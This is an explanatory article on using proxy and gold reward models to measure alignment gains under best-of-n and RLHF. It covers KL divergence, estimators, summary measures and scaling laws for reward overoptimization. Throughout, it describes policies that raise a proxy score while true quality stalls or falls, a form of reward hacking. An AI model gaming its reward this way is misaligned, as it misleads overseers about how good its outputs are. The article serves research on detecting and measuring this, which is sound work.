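# Choosing proxy and gold reward models to evaluate language model alignment

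## What are proxy and gold reward models, and why use both?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores to select good responses or to train a model to write them. To test a new method for doing either, researchers often use two reward models. The method optimizes against the proxy reward model (or proxy), as it would in ordinary use. The gold reward model (or gold model) stands in for the true quality of the responses. The method doesn't use it to select or train anything. Researchers use it to score the results, so they can check whether the responses improved or only scored higher on the proxy.

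### Training a reward model

Most reward models start from comparisons. A person, or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a number, and adjust the network until the marked responses tend to score higher. The standard way to do this, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. For responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it reads:

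P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A an 82% chance of winning the comparison. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, this loss is 0.20 and the network changes little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training makes a much larger change that lowers A's score and raises B's.

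The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and comparing raw scores from two reward models requires first putting them on a common scale. The labels are also relative, since, as Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to be better than the other one in the pair and may still be incorrect.

### Best-of-n, RLHF and the KL penalty

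The language model being optimized is called the policy, and the model it started from is the reference policy. The reference policy has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first. This doesn't change the policy's weights, so all the computation happens at inference.

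Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights instead. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates so that no single batch of scores can change the policy too much. Newer related algorithms such as GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. PPO trains a second network to predict it, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

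Left unchecked, this process can move the policy far from where it began. Researchers measure the distance with the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, in units called nats. To estimate it, they sample many responses from the optimized policy, calculate how many times likelier each one is under that policy than under the reference policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically. At 3 nats, a typical response is about 20 times as likely under the optimized policy as under the reference policy.

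Most RLHF training subtracts a KL penalty from the reward model's score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early application of RLHF to large language models, wrote the reward for a response y to a prompt x as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, a response that is 20 times as likely under π as under π_ref loses 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

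### Why the proxy's own score is not enough

A rise in the proxy score is not enough to show that best-of-n or RLHF improved a model's responses, because both methods optimize that score. Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest proxy score, so the average proxy score of the kept responses rises with n regardless of what the proxy measures. Suppose a proxy assigned random scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses would score about 1.8 on average, but it would be no better than the other 15.

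Testing on new prompts does not fix this problem. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. If the proxy favors wordy, confident answers, a policy that has learned to give them will score highly on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the proxy itself. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

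Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with human raters. They trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization made the summaries better. With further optimization, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is called overoptimization, where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

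A proxy score can be misleading even if the gold score only stalls. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against proxies under a KL penalty and also scored them with two gold models. Gold scores levelled off but did not collapse. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. Anyone relying on the proxy alone would have counted that share as improvement.

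So the evaluator must be different from the model that supplied the reward. To avoid "circular evaluation", *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on language models that explain abnormalities in medical images, used one model to supply the training reward and a panel of three models from other families to judge the reasoning. But this kind of separation is a matter of degree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval often serves as both the training signal and the final test, so the failures of the two are correlated. A confident falsehood that fools the people who label the training pairs will probably also fool the people who rate the finished policy.

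### Why a model replaces the human raters

Most of these tests are meant to predict human judgement. People could in principle do all the scoring, but paying them costs too much for the questions researchers ask. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, or $242 to rate one policy on 805 instructions. A win rate near 50%, measured on 805 comparisons, has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point difference between methods can't be distinguished from noise. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, at about four times the cost.

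A study of overoptimization also needs more than one measurement per method, because it has to track quality as optimization proceeds, for several proxies, and fit a curve to the results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model instead of human labellers because the effects are small and the curves need many measurements. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to study best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Generating these 12.5 million responses and scoring them with both the proxy and gold models took about 700 GPU hours. One human comparison per response, at the crowdworkers' rate above, would have cost $3.75 million. A cheaper design would send people only the selected responses, but it would need new human comparisons for every new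 proxy and every new method.

A fixed gold model is also more consistent than human raters. People disagree with one another; in the summarization project, even the researchers agreed on only 73% of pairs. A published gold model gives the same text essentially the same score next year and in another laboratory. However, the score is not guaranteed to reflect what a person would mean by quality, so researchers need to check that separately.

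There are two ways to set up the pair of models. A gold-labelled proxy learns from preference labels that the gold model produced, so the gold model replaces human labellers in both training and final scoring. Wang and colleagues trained their proxies this way. A separately trained proxy learns from labels from another source. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, the proxies were trained on a public preference dataset, and an existing public reward model served as gold.

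### Two aims in choosing a proxy

A developer choosing a proxy wants the one that yields the best policy, but an evaluator testing a method wants to know whether the method's benefit will carry over to the proxies other people have. The evaluator should therefore use a proxy that is imperfect in the way real ones are.

Developers usually begin with accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which a reward model gives the better response the higher score. This is a reasonable start, but it is incomplete. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly with results under best-of-n. It predicted PPO results less well, because the best reward model also depended on the training set-up, including whether it shared a base model with the policy. Benchmarks can also mislead because their responses come from other models. *What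 Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that RLHF applies a reward model only to what the current policy writes, and accuracy on that text may be quite different.

Some proxy errors help training. Suppose the reference policy often writes a mediocre answer and seldom an excellent one. Training on perfectly correct scores can make the mediocre answer more likely and then stall for a long time, whereas a proxy that wrongly gives that answer a low score prevents the stall. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this can happen for a simplified policy with a single prompt. They also built versions of accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm to training. These usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

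An evaluator worries instead that the proxy may be too good, since many methods are designed to cope with a faulty one. For example, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a method that gives less weight to a response if a small change to the proxy would reverse the direction of the update. With a flawless proxy, such a method would have nothing to correct, and the test wouldn't show its value. Coste and colleagues therefore damaged their proxies on purpose. They flipped 25% of the gold model's labels before training on them, because human annotators disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs or more. Their method, which combines the scores of several proxies, improved the final gold score under best-of-n by up to about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy.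 The method and gold model were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the proxies.

Randomly flipping labels makes a proxy worse but not necessarily realistic, because real reward models also have systematic biases. The larger reward model in the summarization project was biased towards longer summaries, which random flips alone would not be expected to cause. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

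The two aims conflict most clearly in a study by Dubois and colleagues, who imitated human annotators with prompted language models instead of a gold reward model. One version used a single GPT-4 prompt, which gave consistent labels. The other used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the labels, so that they would vary as much as human labels do. Proxies trained on the noisy labels reproduced the overoptimization that appears with human labels. Proxies trained on the clean GPT-4 labels showed none, and they made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, although human raters had given PPO the higher win rate against an older OpenAI model, 55% to 51%. The noisy labels are therefore clearly the better choice for an evaluator, but they are the worse choice for a developer. When people compared the resulting policies with the same OpenAI model, PPO trained on the noisy labels won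 43% of the time, no better than the 44% of the policy it started from, while PPO trained on the clean labels won 50%.

The seven-point gap between the two PPO policies is nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it comes from one pair of training runs on one 7-billion-parameter model. The two sets of labels also differed both in noise and in the number of prompts used to produce them, with one set coming from a single prompt and the other from 13. When the team varied the simulator's components, overoptimization was strongest with the full pool and the flipped labels together, and it seemed to appear with the flipped labels alone.

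## How are gains under the proxy and the gold model measured?

To test an alignment method, researchers plot the average proxy score and the average gold score against the amount of optimization. They can calculate both curves from a single batch of responses for best-of-n, but have to take new measurements throughout training for RLHF.

### Calculating a best-of-n curve

The researchers choose prompts that were not used to train the proxy and sample N responses to each from the reference policy. Both reward models score every response. For each prompt, the researchers rank the responses by proxy score, from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). They want to know the average gold score of the response that best-of-n would return, for every n up to N.

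*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes an efficient way to estimate the gold score of the response with the highest proxy score among n. It draws a single set of N responses, finds the response with the highest proxy score in every possible group of n, and averages the gold scores of those responses. A simpler method is to draw n responses, record the gold score of the one with the highest proxy score, and repeat with new responses. This is less efficient because each repetition uses n responses for one measurement, and the responses drawn for n = 64 are not reused in the estimate for n = 32.

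Nobody has to list the groups. The response of rank i wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) such groups out of C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If g(i) is the gold score of the response of rank i, the expected gold score for the prompt is:

G(n) = Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × g(i), summed from i = n to i = N

The same weights applied to the proxy scores give the expected proxy score, and averaging over prompts gives the two curves.

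Suppose four responses have proxy scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3.

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy score | Expected proxy score | Expected gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.717 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.825 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 |

Choosing between two responses helps a little, because it usually eliminates the worst one. Choosing among all four always returns the response with a gold score of 0.3, which is worse than picking at random, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

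The estimator is unbiased because every group of n responses is a valid best-of-n draw. It also makes much better use of the responses than redrawing does. With 256 responses and n = 128, redrawing gives two measurements per prompt, while the estimator averages over about 6 × 10^75 groups. These groups overlap heavily, so precision improves far less than it would with that many independent groups. The top-ranked response has a weight of n/N, which is one half at n = 128, and at n = N the estimate depends on that response alone. The curve is therefore noisiest at its right-hand end, though it still looks smooth there because estimates at neighbouring values of n depend on the same few responses. Researchers can reduce the noise by drawing several times more responses than the largest n of interest, or by adding prompts.

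Curves for single prompts are erratic even when the average is well behaved. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, their proxy selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 one about a pothole, with 0.55. The proxy score of the selected answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95. (The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it isn't a perfect judge of riddles.)

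### The KL divergence of best-of-n

To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers usually convert n into a KL divergence from the reference policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.86 for n = 128 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula follows from the ranks alone. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that have a lower proxy score than a given response. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies a response's probability by this factor. Log u averages −1/n over the selected responses, so the logarithm of the factor averages log n − (n − 1)/n. The calculation doesn't depend on the proxy's quality, so an excellent proxy and a random one both move the policy by 3.86 nats at n = 128.

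Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It assumes that the n responses are all different. Their simplest counterexample is a policy that gives one of two answers, each half the time. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that always gives the better answer, whose KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value rises without limit.

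The approximation is good when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. Long, open-ended responses usually meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already inaccurate when n was about 20. Beirami and colleagues propose another formula that uses the reference policy's probability of the selected response, and it stayed close to the true value in their examples.

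They conclude that published curves based on the formula are conservative, since best-of-n achieves its reward at a smaller KL divergence than the plots show. This favors best-of-n only where a curve is rising. If the gold score has begun to fall, the fall also starts at a smaller KL divergence than the plots show.

### Measuring an RL run

RLHF changes the policy, so researchers need new responses for each point on the curve. At regular checkpoints, they have the current policy answer a fixed set of held-out prompts and score the answers with both models. Wang and colleagues did this every 10 steps in 600-step runs, using 500 prompts. They chose the short interval after a pilot run had passed 4 nats before its first measurement. That left no data for the early part of the curve, the only part that overlaps with best-of-n.

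For an RL policy, the choice of KL estimator also matters. The plain estimate, an average of log ratios, is correct on average but noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. A common fix adds π_ref/π − 1, which averages zero, to each log ratio and keeps the estimate from going negative. However, the variance of the adjusted estimate can be unbounded, because a sampled response that is far more likely under the reference policy than under the RL policy contributes a very large ratio.

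Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the squared log ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommends this estimate as good though biased. The bias is small for similar policies but can become large. If every response had a log ratio of 3, the true KL divergence would be 3 nats and this estimate would be 4.5. With a log ratio of 10, it would be 50. (Applying the estimate to single tokens, whose log ratios are smaller, reduces the problem.)

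Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which calculates the exact KL divergence at each position in a sampled response from the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The plain estimate uses only the token that the policy sampled. The new estimator is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimate's. It needs almost no extra computation because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Since studies use different estimators, a KL divergence of 50 nats in one paper may not match 50 nats in another.

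Best-of-n and RL would not be comparable at equal KL divergence even with a perfect estimate. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the reference policy already writes, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. Each RL step starts from the previous step's policy, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that divergence may be unrelated to reward, because a policy can change its wording without affecting either score. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the RL policies finished 112 to 261 nats from the reference policy, while best-of-256 reached at most about 4.5.

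A plot of gold score against KL divergence will therefore make RL look slow both to improve and to overoptimize. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, makes the same point: "not all nats are equal". When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. RL at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score is the better horizontal axis for comparing optimization methods that share a proxy, but it works less well for comparing proxies, since each has its own scale.

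### Putting two reward models on one scale

Training on comparisons leaves the zero point of a reward model's scores arbitrary. The unit is also hard to compare across models, because it depends on how confidently each model learned to separate the responses in its training pairs. Gains can instead be measured in standard deviations of each model's scores on ordinary responses. Suppose optimization raises the average proxy score from 2.0 to 5.0 and the average gold score from 10.0 to 10.6. If the standard deviations are 2.0 for the proxy and 0.8 for the gold model, the gains are 1.5 and 0.75 standard deviations. Half of the improvement under the proxy then also appears under the gold model, compared with a fifth in raw scores.

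To make this conversion, researchers score a shared reference set of responses with both models, then subtract each model's mean from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues used the pooled responses of their three starting policies to held-out prompts, and kept the means and standard deviations fixed. Recalculating them at every checkpoint would erase the gain the test is supposed to measure.

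Gao and colleagues used a different scale. They set the reference policy's average to zero for every model, gave the gold scores a variance of 1, and rescaled each proxy so that its scores predicted the gold model's preferences, including their strength, as accurately as possible. This shrinks the scores of a weak proxy, whereas standardizing gives weak and strong proxies the same spread. The choice affects the size of the gap between the curves, so gaps from studies that scaled their scores differently aren't comparable. In the simplest case, where standardized proxy and gold scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, best-of-n gains only 0.7 standard deviations of gold score for each standard deviation of proxy score. A gap of 30% is therefore present from the start and doesn't mean that heavier optimization has made anything worse.

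A win rate avoids the problem of units. It is the share of comparisons in which the gold model scores the optimized response above one from the reference policy, so it counts a slight improvement as much as a large one. The same win rate computed with the proxy is nearly useless for best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most n/(n + 1), and it comes close to that limit for any proxy when repeated responses and tied scores are rare.

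### Summary measures

Researchers usually reduce the two curves to one or two numbers. If the scores in the four-response example are already on a common scale, the main measures come out as follows:

| n | Gold gain | Proxy-gold gap | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.158 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −0.025 | 0.350 | 1.08 |
| 4 | −0.175 | 0.575 | 1.44 |

Gold gain is the average gold score after optimization minus the reference policy's average. Of these measures, it is the closest to what a user of the method cares about, but it describes a single stopping point. In the example, gold gain is slightly positive at n = 2 and negative at n = 4, so a study that reported only one of these values would be misleading. Gold gain also depends on the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, although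 the larger policy performed better overall. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same reference policy.

The peak gold score is the highest point on the gold curve, 0.533 in the example. It shows how much a method could achieve with ideal stopping. Developers usually can't stop there because they lack the gold scores needed to find the peak. The measured peak also tends to be too high, because the maximum of many noisy measurements is partly luck. When Wang and colleagues simulated runs in which the true gold score never fell, subtracting the final score from the highest one still gave an average loss of 0.09 standard deviations. Smoothing the curve first and averaging the last few measurements cut this false loss to 0.02.

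The proxy-gold gap is the gain in proxy score minus the gain in gold score. It measures how far the proxy overstated the improvement, but it doesn't show whether the gold score rose. A gap of 0.5 could come from a proxy gain of 2.0 and a gold gain of 1.5, or from a proxy gain of 0.3 and a gold loss of 0.2.

Wang and colleagues divide the gap by the proxy gain and call the result the capture index:

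capture index = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

An index of 0 means the gold gain matched the proxy gain, and 1 means there was no gold gain. An index above 1 means the gold score fell, and one below 0 means it rose more than the proxy score. Because the index is a ratio, it is unstable when the proxy gain is small, so Wang and colleagues calculate it only for proxy gains of at least 0.25 standard deviations. That rule would exclude the value for n = 2 in the table.

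The index also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. A method that gains only 0.3 on both models has a perfect score of 0, while one that gains 2.0 on the proxy and 1.4 on the gold model scores 0.3 and is much more useful. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues occasionally replaced the proxy score with the gold score during training and subtracted a large penalty if the proxy score had been too high. This cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but the policy's win rate according to separate language-model judges rose only from 66.6% to 67.2%.

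Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, summarize the whole curve instead of one point. They plot both scores under best-of-n against x, the square root of the KL divergence, and fit each with a curve of the form x(α − βx), which Gao and colleagues had found to describe gold scores well. With f as the gold curve and g as the proxy curve, the degree of overoptimization is:

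γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Both integrals run from zero to the largest distance tested. γ is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve, and a value of zero means that the curves coincide. Kim and colleagues used γ to rank reward models for mathematics, with n up to 1,024. They calculated it once with another reward model as gold and once with the correctness of the final answer as gold.

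Because γ covers the whole range, an unlucky stopping point affects it less, but it still depends heavily on where the range ends. For example, with a gold curve of x(1 − 0.3x) and a proxy curve of x(1 − 0.1x), γ is 0.21 if the test stops at x = 1.2 (n of about 10) and 0.62 if it continues to x = 2.4 (n of nearly 900). The absolute value in the formula also treats a gold curve above the proxy curve as being as bad as one below it, and the fitted shape can't represent a gold score that rises and then stays level.

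None of these numbers can replace the curves. Gold gain at a stopping point chosen in advance is the best single number for choosing between two methods. The gap and the ratios are more useful for explaining a difference in gold gain than as the sole basis for ranking methods.

### Uncertainty

The thousands of responses in a best-of-n test can make the results look more certain than they are. Responses to the same prompt provide little evidence about how the method would do on other prompts, so the number of prompts limits the precision. If the gold gain varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, a test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03, however many responses each prompt has.

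Researchers often calculate the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, recalculate the summary measure, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. For a peak or a ratio, they should recalculate the whole measure each time, because its error is not just the error of one average. When two methods use the same prompts, bootstrapping the difference between them is better because it removes the variation due to some prompts being harder than others.

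Measured gains depend on random seeds as well as prompts. Two proxies trained on the same data with different seeds can prefer different responses, and two RL runs with the same proxy can produce different policies. If the gold gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error with three seeds is about 0.06, and adding prompts won't reduce it. Wang and colleagues ran three seeds for each main combination of policy and proxy and resampled both prompts and seeds. Coste and colleagues used three PPO seeds for their main comparison and one for most others, where they had seen little variation, but averaged their single-proxy results over five proxies. A confidence interval that accounts only for variation between prompts applies only to the proxy and run tested, so it doesn't show whether the method would help with another proxy trained in the same way.

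### Computing cost

Best-of-n takes much more compute at high KL divergences because each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7. The best-of-12,500 test by Coste and colleagues took about 700 GPU hours and reached only 8.4 nats. Reaching 10 nats requires n of about 60,000, which would take nearly 3,400 GPU hours at the same rate. In OpenAI's summarization work, RL typically reached about 10 nats before true quality started to fall, so a best-of-n test that stops at a few hundred responses may end well before any decline would appear.

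At moderate n, comparing many proxies takes less compute with best-of-n than with RL. The responses and their gold scores can be reused, so each new proxy only has to score the same responses. That can still be a lot of scoring, and Kim and colleagues report more than 500,000 model evaluations for each reward model. RL needs a new training run for every proxy, seed and penalty strength. Wang and colleagues used 67 GPU hours on scoring for best-of-256, with three policies and proxies of several families and training-set sizes. Their 12 main RL runs took 362 GPU hours and covered only two policies and two proxies. Kim and colleagues tested all 14 of their reward models with best-of-n, but because of limited compute, they tested only ten with PPO on one policy and nine on the other.

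## What happens when the proxy learns from the gold model's labels?

In the most controlled test, the gold model labels the proxy's training pairs. The proxy then has a known target, and researchers can generate as many labels as they like. They can change one thing at a time, such as the size of the proxy or the number of comparisons, and measure how the gold gain changes. Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, and several later studies have repeated it with newer models.

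### The original experiment

Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and all the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. For each comparison, a policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as preferred. The team made 100,000 comparisons, trained the proxies on 90,000 of them and kept the rest to check the proxies' accuracy. The labels had no noise, so the higher-scoring response won whether it led by 0.01 points or by 3. The team also tried drawing the labels at random, but this gave noisier results.

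They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n (n up to 60,000) and with PPO. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

The curves are simplest as functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gold gain closely followed these formulas:

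Best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

RL: gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

Researchers fit a and b separately for each method and proxy. A larger a means more gain per unit of distance, and a larger b means the gain per unit shrinks faster as the distance grows.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For RL, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

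| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold gain peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 responses per prompt. The gain returns to zero at 16 nats. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.2 for RL, the gain peaks at 0.9 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and returns to zero at 148 nats. The decline is more gradual for RL because its losses depend on the logarithm of d.

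Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment with n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new gold scores followed the curve it predicted. Support for the RL formula is weaker. The team preferred it to several alternatives because it fitted and extrapolated better, but it can't be right at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

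They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grow only roughly in proportion to d. This is a weakness of Kim and colleagues' overoptimization measure γ, which requires fitting the best-of-n formula to the proxy curve as well.

### Proxy size, training data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For RL, a single value of a fit all the proxies, and b fell as they grew. A modest fall in b can move the RL peak a long way because b is in the exponent. In the example above, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gold gain at the peak from 0.9 to 1.5.

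Because these trends are so regular, a researcher can train a few small proxies and forecast the peak for a larger one. However, the largest proxy had only half as many parameters as the gold model, so the trends may not hold for proxies at least as large as the gold model.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A proxy that gives both responses in every pair equal odds has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially. The proxies therefore needed new comparisons rather than more training steps. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones before they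 clearly beat chance. This result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artifact of their set-up.

The size of the policy made less difference. The larger of the two policies gained less, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, although one might have expected it to. The comparison covers only two policies, both small by current standards, so it is weak evidence that policy size doesn't matter.

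At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no higher. The penalty only made a run settle closer to the reference policy, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. A researcher whose new method keeps the policy close to its starting point should therefore compare it with early stopping as well as with unrestricted training. Gao and colleagues suspect that the result for the KL penalty is particularly sensitive to the training settings.

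Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with openly available models, using a 7B gold model and proxies of up to 1.3B parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) extended the design to judges that write their verdicts as text, using a 32B gold judge and proxies of 0.6B to 14B.

### Why the peak rises slowly with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the peak gold gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

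The main reason is that exceptional responses are rare. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 responses is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above. The expected quality of the best of m responses grows roughly like √(2 log m). Each comparison involves only two responses, so M comparisons can at most help a policy find the best of 2M.

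Aouad and colleagues make this precise with a simplified model. It contains a large pool of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p reflects how useful comparisons made for some prompts are for others. A policy sees the results of M comparisons and then picks a suitable response. K is the limit on its average KL divergence from a reference policy that ignores the gold scores. In units of the gold standard deviation, no such policy can have an expected gold gain above:

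√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K in this formula comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the gold score, measured from the mean, where t is any positive number. The reference policy ignores the gold scores, so the scores of its picks follow the original normal distribution, and the logarithm is t²/2. This gives:

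t × gain ≤ K + t²/2, so gain ≤ K/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K). Best-of-16 with perfect scores comes close to this limit. It moves the policy by 1.84 nats, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the expected gain is 1.77.

The term with M comes from counting responses. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which 2pM on average suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so picking one that wasn't compared yields no gain on average. The policy can therefore do no better than if it knew the exact gold score of every compared response and picked the best suitable one.

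Let Z be that response's lead over the mean, or zero if it has none. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × score) over the suitable compared responses, again measuring scores from the mean. The average of this sum is at most 2pM × e^(t²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is no more than the logarithm of this number, which gives:

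average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + t/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit is 3.9 standard deviations if pM is 1,000 and 4.9 if pM is 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only 27%.

A well-chosen set of comparisons can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and gives their full ranking. If K is large, a policy that picks the best suitable response then gains about √(2 log(p√(2M))). This is below the limit by a factor of about √2 when M is large, because log √M is half of log M. The gain grows in the same way with noisy labels, although this growth may take more comparisons to appear.

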